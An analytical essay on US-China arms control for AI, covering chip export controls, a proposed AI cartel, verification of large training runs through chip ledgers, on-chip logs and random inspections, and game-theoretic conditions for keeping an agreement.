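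Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in one quarter of 2025 after the US government required licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. Yet Nvidia's total revenue had more than doubled in the year to January 2025, because customers elsewhere bought almost everything it could make. The controls mostly slowed Nvidia's growth, but they would hurt it far more in a weaker market.

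Other suppliers sold more than before. China accounted for about 14 per cent of ASML's sales in 2022 and about 36 per cent in 2024, as Chinese factories bought older machines that were still allowed. According to the trade association SEMI, China's total spending on chip-making equipment rose from $28 billion to almost $50 billion over the same two years.

Export controls have had a mixed effect on China's own chip industry. Controls on foreign chips give Chinese designers such as Huawei customers they might not otherwise have, while controls on equipment limit how many chips Chinese factories can make. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department estimated in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Some of Huawei's chips contained processors that TSMC had made for an intermediary, so the supply was not entirely domestic. Beijing was subsidising chip factories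 long before 2022, and nobody can say how much of its later investment it would have made without the controls.

Dodge and Hochberg would accept these costs and go further. They think AI weapons and ordinary business rely on the same technology, so whatever an agreement leaves open to Chinese companies is also open to the Chinese army. They expect that China would cheat while American courts held American firms to the rules. They therefore want Washington and its allies to deny China chips, tools, software, cloud access and skilled people, and they cite estimates that the West's advantage in these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years.

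Their point about overlap is serious, and no definition of legitimate competition removes it. But their own remedy has the same weakness. They argue that inspectors could never keep track of computing time, yet the controls they recommend on cloud access and on chips already in circulation would require someone to do so. They also describe how badly governments enforce the present controls. If these problems can be solved well enough for denial, some of the same methods would be available for an agreement.

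### The AI cartel proposal

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, political scientists who contributed to the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, agree that limits on AI itself are hopeless. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where military and civilian uses look alike and are spread throughout the economy, so inspectors could not check one without learning secrets about the other. Unlike Dodge and Hochberg, they conclude that the leading states and companies should deliberately make military AI look different from civilian AI.

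Their precedent is rockets. In the early 1960s, American and Soviet long-range missiles and space launchers were kept at similar sites. By the 1970s the armed forces had moved their missiles into hardened silos, while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. Observers could then tell the two apart, although nobody had made the change for that reason.

An AI cartel would create such differences deliberately. Members might put cryptographic watermarks in military systems, run them on separate hardware and isolated networks, and require them to explain their decisions in a way a person can follow. Auditors would check for these features. The cartel would apply stricter conditions to non-members and supply military AI or security guarantees only to those that adopted its standards.

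Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join for commercial reasons. Certified timber sells for more, and diamond traders benefit from governments' customs checks under the Kimberley Process, a scheme against the trade in conflict diamonds. American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from its regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

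The proposal would greatly help legitimate competition inside the cartel, because companies could sell civilian models without inspections and armies could modernise openly. But a state could leave the watermark off any system it wanted to hide, such as an attack drone, and an inspector would learn nothing from its absence. The scheme would need a severe penalty for unmarked military systems and some other way to find them.

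Chemical firms feared exclusion because the convention would cover most of the world market, but an AI cartel without China would have much less to withhold. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the cartel could work only if cheating brought a small, short-lived advantage and the rules did not reveal corporate secrets. They would not expect it to work if reaching artificial general intelligence first gave one state an overwhelming lead. The proposal also sets different rules for members and everyone else, which is close to what China and the Non-Aligned Movement already object to.

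### Four hard cases

**A commercial data centre that also serves an army.** Suppose a cloud company rents out 50,000 H100 chips and an army buys a tenth of the computing time. Having a military customer cannot by itself make the data centre illegitimate. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared a Pentagon cloud contract since 2022, so a rule against such work would cover much of the American cloud industry. The army may lawfully use its share for payroll, maintenance or intelligence.

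The army's share is still large enough to matter, since 5,000 H100s running at full speed could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about eight months. Under the chemical convention, a firm must declare whether a plant is multi-purpose but can continue its other business. A similar rule would require the cloud company to declare the site and report any large run, whoever the customer was. Separate military buildings would be easier to inspect and would keep the banks' data out of a likely wartime target, but the army would pay more than it does for shared facilities.

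**Publishing an open-weight model** gives a product away, which is an ordinary way to win customers. Undercutting a competitor is not grounds for arms control, even if, as Dodge and Hochberg allege, Chinese developers release models to damage the finances of American ones. If a developer distilled a rival's model in breach of contract, the rival has a commercial grievance that courts can handle.

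A restriction on publishing a model is justified only if the model adds a specific danger, such as substantial help with a biological weapon, beyond what people can already download. Even if the rule were worded neutrally, it would affect Chinese companies more than their American competitors, because they depend more on publishing their models. Beijing would probably want something in return, such as access to chips, and would have reason to insist that Chinese examiners take part in testing models for such dangers.

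**Chip sales to a neutral state.** If a neutral country orders 20,000 advanced chips for its hospitals and universities, the end-use certificate that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires for sales to non-members offers a model for handling the sale. Sellers would also have to watch for the buyer renting the chips to remote users, which certificates for chemicals did not have to cover.

One way to tell whether a condition of sale serves non-proliferation or competition is to ask whether the seller would impose it on a buyer that traded with nobody else. In May 2025 the Commerce Department made a legal objection to Huawei's Ascend chips themselves, warning that using them could violate American export rules because Huawei had probably made them with restricted American technology. If Washington refused the hospitals' order because the country also bought Huawei equipment, it would be using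 non-proliferation as a pretext to compete for a customer.

ArduPilot is free autopilot software that hobbyists developed to fly model aircraft along a planned route. Farmers and surveyors use it, and Ukraine reportedly used it in its drone attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to cut the time needed to adapt civilian technology for military use from months to hours.

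The autopilot should stay free of controls. Thousands of people have copies, it has many peaceful uses, and no one proposes to give up the ability to keep an aircraft level. A rule could instead apply to software that selects human targets, or to the armed drone as a whole. Such a rule would not stop someone from attaching a grenade to a farm drone, which armed groups have already done without any advanced AI.

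## Verification without giving away secrets

The fifth premise is that states can verify compliance without revealing too much secret information. Verification is both technical and political. The technical part is monitoring, such as counting chips, photographing buildings or reading electricity meters. Governments then judge compliance by deciding what the evidence means, how much doubt they can accept and how to respond to a suspected breach.

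If a data centre uses a fifth more electricity in March than its owner declared, the cause could be a secret training run, a heatwave or a faulty meter. Monitors can report the discrepancy, but governments have to decide whether to treat it as a violation. Nuclear inspections work the same way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reports serious doubts to the United Nations and leaves the response to states.

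A dispute from early 1963 shows how much verification depends on political judgement. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites, which would also give them a chance to spy. As Daley recounts in *Proving the Negative* (2026), the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty that government was willing to accept, and neither came from a seismologist. Better seismometers would have reduced the uncertainty, but Washington would still have had to decide how much to tolerate. The two sides also disagreed about procedures and wording, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

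### The trade-off between transparency and security

If an arms race would leave two rivals roughly where they started, both would save money by agreeing to avoid it, but such agreements have been very rare. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this mainly to monitoring, which must reveal enough about a state's arming to prove compliance, but not so much that the state becomes less secure. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, which summarises a talk by Vaynman, explains that information collected to monitor an agreement can also reveal other capabilities or targets. For example, an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre also learns where it is and how well its owner guards it.

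An agreement is therefore possible only if each side can tolerate as much access as the other needs. Both the need and the tolerance changed during the Cold War. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the Soviet Union rejected inspections under the SALT I agreements of 1972 because it feared espionage, so each side relied on its own satellites and other intelligence. By 1987 the Soviet Union was willing to admit American inspectors to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The START I treaty of 1991 extended inspections to long-range missiles, but either side could suspend nearly all of them while it dispersed its forces in a crisis. The negotiators evidently thought that inspections that were safe in peacetime might help an attacker find missiles in a war.

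The change in the 1980s owed at least as much to politics as to technology. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), according to New Books Network's summary, that domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible between adversaries. That fits the Soviet case, since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985.

### Silos, fermenters and data centres

The access a check requires also depends on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe classify technologies by two properties. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. Monitors have to look more closely when it is low. The second is integration, or how deeply the technology is embedded in military organisations and the civilian economy. If a technology is highly integrated, a closer look exposes many things unrelated to the agreement.

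Missile silos are easy to verify because no civilian business needs one, so satellites could count them under SALT I without revealing trade secrets. Biotechnology is hard to verify because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory may contain valuable processes that its owner wants to hide from competitors. Daley uses this comparison to help explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing system of inspections, though he adds that disputes over export controls and defensive research also contributed.

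AI computing falls between missile silos and fermenters in how easily it can be verified. A cluster of thousands of chips is a conspicuous industrial installation, more like a silo, but outsiders cannot see what it is computing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a beneficial model and training a criminal one need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. Military and civilian uses are also closely integrated, because one cluster may serve commercial customers, scientists and intelligence agencies.

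The wording of a rule can make AI computing easier or harder to verify. If a rule forbids military training runs, inspectors have to find out what each run is for, which means examining the data and code. If it instead requires a declaration for every run above a certain size, they only have to establish how much computation took place, which is more like counting missile silos. However, the rule then also covers large civilian runs that threaten nobody.

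### Checking a rule on large training runs

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every training run above 10^26 operations before it starts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), divides the task of verifying such agreements into showing that declared computing complies with the rules and showing that no undeclared computing exists. To check declared computing, inspectors must confirm that a run was what its owner claims and that it met any agreed conditions. To rule out undeclared computing, they must account for all the time on known chips and look for hidden ones. A party that cheats will choose the method least likely to be detected, so excellent checks on declared runs cannot make up for poor checks on hidden chips.

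The process starts with a ledger at the factories. Each chip has a serial number, and the ledger records its manufacture, every sale and its destruction. A country should then have as many chips as it has made or imported, minus those it has exported or destroyed. Monitors would watch the few plants that make advanced chips, as American and Soviet monitors once watched missile assembly plants. Baker describes teams of 30 who lived beside a plant and, without going inside, checked anything leaving it that was big enough to hold a banned missile. Monitors at a chip-packaging plant could similarly count the output without seeing how the plant works, but they would have to check small parcels as well as lorries.

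Owners would then declare where their chips are. Even a false declaration helps, because it commits a government to details that other evidence may contradict. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. The agency was investigating a building that it later judged very likely to have been a secret reactor.

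Satellite images and electricity records can be used to check the list of sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every smaller one. The difference is mostly due to cooling. A 10-megawatt data centre needs an array of cooling towers that looks odd from above on a fairly small building, whereas a 1-megawatt site can use the same equipment as a hospital or hotel. Electricity use is a weaker clue because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily day and night. Neither method shows what a data centre is computing.

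Inspectors would need records from the chips. In Shavit's design, a chip's built-in software briefly pauses the chip at random moments and copies the part of the model held in its memory. The software then calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint that would change if the copy did. The hash goes into a log that the owner cannot alter, and the copy stays with the owner. The owner also keeps a transcript of each training run, containing the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.

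An inspector who finds a hash can demand the matching transcript. The two sides then test whether the training it describes would have produced that hash. If so, the transcript shows how large the run was. The inspector does not need to take the weights away, but the two sides would need to run the test on a computer that neither could secretly control. Baker and colleagues want small clusters that both governments can physically guard.

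This part of the system is still being researched. Some security features it would use, such as checks on the software a chip loads when it starts, are already common. But Shavit accepts that many older chips lack the necessary hardware and that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections. Baker and colleagues suggest checking chips with external devices, such as sensors that measure power use and network taps that record the data passing between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic at the connection between a data centre and the outside world instead. This would produce raw evidence of how the computers were used, which inspectors would still have to interpret to reach a finding. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around both chip-based and external devices until engineers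 make substantial progress.

Inspections would find signs of physical tampering that remote checks miss. Under managed access, the host controls what inspectors see, as long as the inspectors can answer the agreed question. Under New START, the hosts opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the warheads, so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. For AI, Shavit suggests taking randomly chosen chips to a neutral site after removing their data storage. The inspector would check each chip's serial number, read its log and look for damage, without entering the data centre.

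People who know about a forbidden run may also report it. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as closest to being ready, because they need no new technology. A large run involves many engineers, any of whom might talk. How well these methods work depends on how many people know and how loyal they are, and an engineer who informed on a secret state project would need protection from that state. Such reporting usefully adds to the other checks, but a government could not safely rely on it alone.

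| Step | Available in December 2026 | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chip ledger | Sales records, export licences and public estimates | An international register |
| Declared sites | Public information about most large sites | A duty to declare sites to a rival |
| Satellite and power evidence | Satellites, building permits and electricity records | A reliable way to find small sites |
| Chip records | Some built-in security features | Logs that can withstand tampering by a government |
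| Managed inspections | Decades of nuclear practice | Agreed procedures for chips |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Models from other fields | Channels that staff in both countries could safely use |

Even if every gap were filled, the system would cover only large-scale computing. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to thousands of advanced chips running for months, and note that smaller AI systems may be enough for narrow military purposes. Such monitoring could not verify a ban on autonomous drones or find a copy of a finished model.

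### What random checks can find

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country has declared a million chips and uses 1 per cent of them for a forbidden run. The chance that a random sample of n chips contains no misused ones is 0.99^n. For 300 chips that is about 0.05, so the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one misused chip. The IAEA aims for a similar 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of the most sensitive nuclear material from declared stocks.

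The number of chips inspectors must check depends on the share being misused and hardly at all on how many chips the country has. But a given training run needs a certain number of chips, which is a smaller share of a larger stock. In the example, 1 per cent is 10,000 chips, enough H100s to complete a run of 10^26 operations within months. In a country with 10 million chips, the same 10,000 would be 0.1 per cent. Checking 300 chips would then have a 26 per cent probability of finding a misused one, and inspectors would have to check about 3,000 to restore the probability to 95 per cent.

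The calculation also assumes that an inspector always recognises a misused chip. In Shavit's example, each chip records a snapshot at random times, about once every ten days on average. Over 30 days, about 5 per cent of the misused chips would record nothing, which would lower the chance of detection with 300 checks only slightly, to 94 per cent. If inspectors could identify only half of the misused chips from their logs, the chance of detection would fall to 78 per cent.

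Shavit estimated what this would take worldwide, assuming 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, and a 90 per cent chance of catching any forbidden run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. That would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, 232 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The number of inspections is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the run, so the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 operations would require more than 2,000 inspectors, and a threshold of 10^26 about two dozen.

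However, random checks of declared chips reveal nothing about undeclared ones, because inspectors choose only from the declared list. Even if they examined all million declared chips and found no violations, they could still miss a hidden cluster.

The ledger can reveal chips missing from a country's declaration, which the sample cannot. Suppose it shows that the country has made or imported 1.2 million chips, exported 100,000 and destroyed 50,000. The country should have 1.05 million, so if it declares a million, 50,000 are missing. At the speed of an H100, those could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a little over three weeks. A satellite image or an informant might lead inspectors to some of them, but only the ledger shows how many to look for.

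A ledger is useful only if its errors are small compared with the number of chips a forbidden run needs. In this example, an error of 2 per cent would leave 21,000 chips in doubt, enough to finish the same run in about eight weeks. The present uncertainty is far greater, since Epoch AI located only about 15 per cent of the world's leading AI chips at particular sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that on the order of a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after more work to trace their owners. They conclude that, as dangerous runs come to need fewer chips, detecting hidden capacity is the part of verification most likely to fail.

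Their paper is more optimistic about new production. If monitors can follow every chip from the factory, a country cannot add new chips to a hidden stock, and monitors need to search for old ones only at the start of an agreement. Even then, a government would have to accept some uncertainty about older chips during the early years, when it would probably trust the other side least.

### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

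Better analytical tools may ease the trade-off between verification and secrecy, because an inspector can learn more from less data, but Daley argues that they can also make it worse. AI that can detect a forbidden run from power use and activity logs can also infer other things from the same records. A series of compliance reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures might reveal how reliable a country's computing is in an emergency. A rival can also store the records and analyse them later with better software.

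The effect is easier to see with numbers. Measure access on a scale from 0 to 100, and suppose that one government needs at least 40 to be confident while the other will tolerate up to 60. Any level between 40 and 60 is acceptable to both. Better analysis then lowers the amount needed to 30. But the inspected government realises how much its rival can now infer from each record and will tolerate only 25. The monitoring has improved, and the room for agreement has disappeared. (The numbers are illustrative, and the tolerated level could just as well have fallen only to 55, which would have widened the range.)

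Domestic politics can make this worse. A government that fears spying provides less data, which leaves its rival with more doubt. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification. During the test-ban debates, scientists knew that an explosion in a large underground cavity would produce a weaker seismic signal. How easily a state could use this to hide a test depended on geology, engineering and other evidence it might leave behind. The physics did not determine how much risk was acceptable. Opponents of a ban stressed the assumptions that made cheating look easy, while supporters stressed the difficulties and the risk of getting caught.

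Daley offers no case in which better instruments wrecked a negotiation, and the history of test bans is partly evidence against the warning that they could. A network designed to have about 300 stations now monitors the world for nuclear explosions, and it detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Many states host stations because a seismic signal reveals little about a country apart from its earthquakes and explosions. Better sensors therefore expose few of the monitored states' secrets. Data centre records, however, mix evidence of compliance with information about research and military work, so Daley's warning is most convincing for them.

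His remedy is a requirement he calls filterability. The evidence of compliance should be separable from everything else, and the inspected government should be able to check what monitors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they don't need would not be enough. The soft covers used under New START were a simple physical filter. A digital equivalent might show the inspector only whether an undeclared run had exceeded the threshold, without revealing the model or its data.

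Even yes-or-no answers can reveal something if monitors ask often enough. Daily reports would show the pattern of a laboratory's work much more clearly than quarterly ones. But a cluster of 50,000 chips could finish a large training run within a month, so a quarterly report might arrive after the developer had copied the model. Slow detection also makes cheating more tempting. Negotiators would have to choose an interval short enough to give warning without exposing too much. Daley reports that tests of methods that disclose as little as possible have so far covered six narrowly defined tasks, and calls it conjecture that filterability could hold against a hostile state. No filter can stop an intelligence agency from combining the agreed reports with information from its own sources.

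### What the nuclear record suggests

Baker is more hopeful because states have managed similar problems before. In his review, the strongest widely used systems for verifying non-proliferation, US-Russian missile limits and test bans have had no known major failures. Nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their civilian nuclear plants, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear missiles. A 1998 IAEA report found no substantiated leak of the confidential information that inspectors had collected since 1970, although the agency was assessing its own record.

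Verification was also fairly cheap. The IAEA's budget for it was about $150 million in 2022, and Baker roughly estimates that inspecting AI chips in data centres would cost about the same or less. The nuclear powers volunteered to admit inspectors to their own commercial plants, which eased fears that inspections would put other countries' industries at a disadvantage. The United States and China could make a similar offer to countries that doubted their good faith.

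However, few governments have seriously tested the strongest systems by trying to cheat, and undetected violations would not appear in the record. The weaker systems had serious failures, mostly because they missed what states did not declare, just as sampling misses undeclared chips. The IAEA's original agreements covered only declared sites. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to places the inspectors visited, and the agency learned how advanced it was only after the Gulf War of 1991.

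Governments then negotiated additional protocols that allow inspectors to visit almost any location, with some restrictions, at 24 hours' notice. These give the IAEA much more power to follow up a suspicion, but it still relies mainly on national intelligence agencies to tell it where to look. Reaching a conclusion also takes time. For 2021, the IAEA was still assessing whether undeclared nuclear activities existed in 60 of the 132 states with such protocols.

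AI chips would be harder to track than nuclear material in some ways. Uranium and plutonium are rare and radioactive, and inspectors can find traces of them by wiping a cloth across a wall. Moving a chip leaves no such trace. The IAEA usually inspects material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon, but a large enough cluster can finish a dangerous training run in weeks. Baker is optimistic only if chips can be checked in ways that are secure, affordable and protective of secrets. Two years later, the RAND paper he led still listed many components as unfinished.

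Daley's advice to begin with a limited system is sound because nuclear verification developed that way. The first IAEA inspections covered only research reactors, and the agency spent the 1960s extending them to other declared facilities. Joint technical work can start even earlier. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing ways to detect nuclear explosions before states adopted many of its ideas in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. Daley wants something similar for AI in much shorter cycles, perhaps beginning with unofficial exercises in which laboratories, chip makers and security agencies test what each method detects and which secrets it reveals.

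The ledger is the most urgent part to build. Washington and Beijing can adopt chip logs or inspections later, but each year without a ledger adds more chips whose whereabouts someone will eventually have to reconstruct. The ledger would also need to hold only a serial number, an owner and a location for each new chip, which is far less than the contents of a training run. Locations are still sensitive if a government fears that a rival may attack its data centres, so it might at first agree to share only national totals. Those totals would not reveal a hidden site, but both governments could check later declarations against them.

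## Why rivals would join and keep an agreement

Washington and Beijing could each use a ledger of chips to check whether the other was keeping an agreement, but the ledger would not give either of them a reason to sign one. The sixth premise is that rivals do better by keeping the agreement than by breaking it. Whether this is true depends on what each state gives up, how soon the other would notice a breach, and what would happen next.

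### What made past arms control succeed

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to restrict weapons from antiquity to the ban on cluster munitions. They explain the results by how desirable and how feasible each restriction was. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness, which includes cruel injuries and danger to civilians and political stability. Feasibility depends on whether states are clear about what they have forbidden, can comply in practice, can check on each other, and need only a few countries to agree.

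A weapon's military value matters most in whether rivals will join and keep an agreement to limit it. In 1139 a church council under Pope Innocent II banned the use of crossbows against Christians. Rulers had reason to fear the crossbow because it let a barely trained commoner kill an armoured knight, but they also wanted it for their own armies, and within a few decades it was widely used.

Japan's retreat from firearms was far more successful, and it worked largely by limiting production. After the Tokugawa family had won Japan's civil wars, its government ordered all gunsmiths to move to one city in 1607. Two years later it began paying them salaries whether or not they made guns. Output fell to a few hundred guns a year, and the restraint lasted about 250 years. The government faced no armed rival at home and controlled the only place where anyone made guns. But it could not match the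 American fleet that arrived in 1853 with cannon that fired 64-pound shot, when its own fired shot of six to eight pounds.

Limits on submarines and bombers failed because armed forces could not follow them in combat. A submarine that surfaced to warn a merchant crew gave up the concealment that protected it. Scharre and Lamberth credit fear of reprisal more than law where restraint held in wartime. Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he expected Britain to respond in kind. Germany used poison gas in the Second World War, but never against a power that could retaliate with it.

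The table applies their criteria to rules on AI.

| Criterion | Production rules | Transfer rules |
|---|---|---|
| Military value given up | Possibly very high, and nobody knows how high | Mostly sales and influence, since suppliers keep their own capability |
| Perceived horribleness | Low for chips and data centres | Higher where the buyer might be a terrorist group |
| Clarity | Good for a number of chips or operations, though the number ages | Good for chips and listed weapons, poor for software |
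| Ability to comply | Good, because few firms do large training runs | Good for chips, impossible for weights already published |
| Ability to check | Fair for large sites, poor for hidden chips | Fair for shipments, poor for theft and remote use |
| States needed | The United States and China, plus the chip-making countries | The same few for leading models, many more for drones |

The criteria have no weights, so they can't be combined into an overall score, and it is easier to fit them to a known outcome than to predict a new one. Production rules for the largest training runs look feasible by historical standards, mainly because so few states and firms matter, but the criteria show that such rules are weak on desirability. Scharre and Lamberth warn that armed forces see AI as a "game-changing" technology, and that this perception can block restraint even if it is exaggerated.

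Transfer rules restrict the states that make them less than disarmament treaties do, which helps to explain why suppliers' groups have been easier to form. But they are easier to form only if the suppliers agree on which states should be denied supplies.

Scharre and Lamberth also find that agreements build on earlier ones and that even small results take persistence. The leading powers met to discuss arms control in 17 years between 1874 and 1938.

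### When keeping the agreement pays

Fear of reprisal restrains a state only if its rival would discover a breach in time to respond. A simple model shows how quickly the rival must discover it. Suppose a government receives a benefit of c each quarter while both sides keep the agreement. If it cheats, it receives g each quarter for the T quarters until the rival notices, then r each quarter after the agreement collapses and both sides race again. The government benefits most while cheating undetected and least while racing, so g > c > r. It also cares less about the future than the present, so it values a benefit next quarter at d times the same benefit now, where d is less than 1.

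Keeping the agreement indefinitely is worth c/(1 − d). Cheating is worth (g(1 − d^T) + r × d^T)/(1 − d), which is T quarters of g followed by r forever. Keeping the agreement therefore pays if

d^T ≥ (g − c)/(g − r).

All the numbers in this calculation are illustrative. If c is 3, g is 5, r is 1 and d is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.5, and 0.9^T stays above 0.5 for up to six quarters. Honesty is worth 30 in total, while cheating is worth 28.7 if detection takes six quarters and 30.9 if it takes seven. The table shows the effect of changing one of the values.

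| Change | Right-hand side | Longest safe detection time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | Six quarters |
| Cheating is more tempting (g = 9) | 0.75 | Two quarters |
| The future counts for less (d = 0.8) | 0.50 | Three quarters |
| A race is less bad (r = 2) | 0.67 | Three quarters |
| A race is as good as the agreement (r = 3) | 1.00 | None |

The last row describes much of the disagreement in Washington. A government that expects to win the race has little to fear if the agreement collapses, and once r reaches c, no inspection system is fast enough to keep that government in. Officials who call the American lead the best defence are in effect claiming that r is high. Supporters of an agreement answer that a race is dangerous even for the winner, so r is low for everyone. Better monitoring cannot settle this dispute over the size of r.

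The condition has to hold for each government separately, using that government's own values. T must also include the time the rival's officials take to believe the evidence and act on it, which may be longer than inspectors take to find it.

The model assumes that a government that cheats loses its advantage once caught. If cheating can produce a permanent lead, the government keeps receiving g after the agreement collapses, and no later punishment outweighs it. Inspectors then have to detect the forbidden system early enough for it to be stopped before it is finished. If a secret training run takes four months and the rival needs two months to respond, inspectors have to find it within the first two months.

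That deadline can get shorter even while everyone obeys the agreement. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes two countries that pause their most advanced AI work when the leader is six months ahead. At first the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up, because about four-fifths of its progress came from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of those remain as the gap closes. But both countries keep installing chips, and their computing power doubles every six months, so two years into the pause the follower could catch up in 5.7 months.

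A shorter warning time requires closer monitoring. Once the follower can catch up in less than 6.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter it costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries. In the main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the pause unworkable from the start. Gan compares this with Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the United States and China pause for five years.

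The dates depend on an invented scenario, so they mean little in themselves. The calculation also leaves out the secrets that monitoring reveals, and these would probably make the pause harder to sustain. But the mechanism is convincing, and it is a good reason to limit chip production as well as training runs. If the stock of chips stops growing, the main cause of shrinking warning time disappears, though better software could still shorten it.

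The temptation to cheat also depends on whether a government believes that a permanent lead is possible. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that China sees several races, mostly to apply AI across its economy, while American companies are focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI). If so, Beijing would gain less from cheating than Washington fears, but it would also have less reason to accept limits meant to prevent a danger it doubts. Some Americans suspect that the focus on applications is a cover for an AGI programme, and a statement from Beijing is unlikely to persuade them otherwise.

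### Restraint with a rival and denial to the same rival

The proposal aims to keep relations between the great powers stable and to limit the spread of dangerous capabilities. During the Cold War these aims supported each other, because Washington and Moscow could keep their own nuclear weapons while jointly denying them to everyone else. The restrictions therefore fell mainly on third countries. American chip controls, however, target China, whose consent is the most important to an agreement.

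The Geneva talks of May 2024 showed how this affects negotiations. Biden and Xi had approved a channel on the dangers of AI when they met in California in November 2023, and the talks were its first session. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American concerns about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. The official accounts are consistent with this. *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reported that the Americans had raised misuse of AI by China and others, while Beijing said it had protested against "restrictions and pressure".

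Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, believes that Chinese officials regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that Beijing is as uninterested in AGI or as unaware of its dangers as it claims. Chinese negotiators may have raised export controls because the controls made limits look unfair, or because they risked nothing by complaining and might win concessions. The published accounts fit both explanations, and their named sources are American.

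Export controls did not prevent every agreement. Six months after Geneva, with the controls still in force, Xi joined Biden in the statement on human control of nuclear weapons. That statement did not limit either country's chips or require China to accept a permanent disadvantage. The conflict between restraint and denial therefore seems to obstruct agreements on computing power much more than it obstructs narrow rules on use.

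Events in November 2026 followed the same pattern. Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted the computing power that Chinese firms can rent abroad. A Chinese spokesman promised a response and said the measures violated understandings between the two countries, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The meeting went ahead anyway and produced the understanding on military decisions.

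China can respond by restricting mineral exports. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium, antimony and other critical minerals to the United States was due to expire later that month. Beijing had also so far held off renewing its controls on rare earths, a step that would have wrecked the trade truce. The truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Each government can therefore hurt the other's industry, which makes a bargain possible but also gives both more urgent things to bargain about than training runs.

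Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may already have come close to the most the US-China relationship can support. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. A country in that position has little reason to accept a limit that would keep it second.

### Trading chips for verified limits

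Washington could reconcile the two aims by relaxing its export controls in return for limits that it can check. Under the compliance condition, if better access to chips raises China's benefit from the agreement from 3 to 3.5 a quarter, the longest safe detection time rises from six quarters to nine, because China has more to lose. But the same chips could help a secret programme. If they also raise the benefit of cheating from 5 to 6, the safe time falls back to six quarters.

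The trade must also give Washington enough reason to comply. If giving up part of its lead lowers the American benefit from 3 to 2.5, China must be able to detect American cheating within four quarters, rather than six, to keep Washington from being tempted to cheat.

The H200 sales of 2026 are a poor test of this idea because Washington asked for no limits in return, but they do show that a second-rate concession may not interest Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity of orders" as China builds its own chips, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. A year earlier, Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025) quoted Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying that China would not accept degraded chips. Washington would probably have to offer its best chips or the machines to make them, and it could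 not take either back after a breach.

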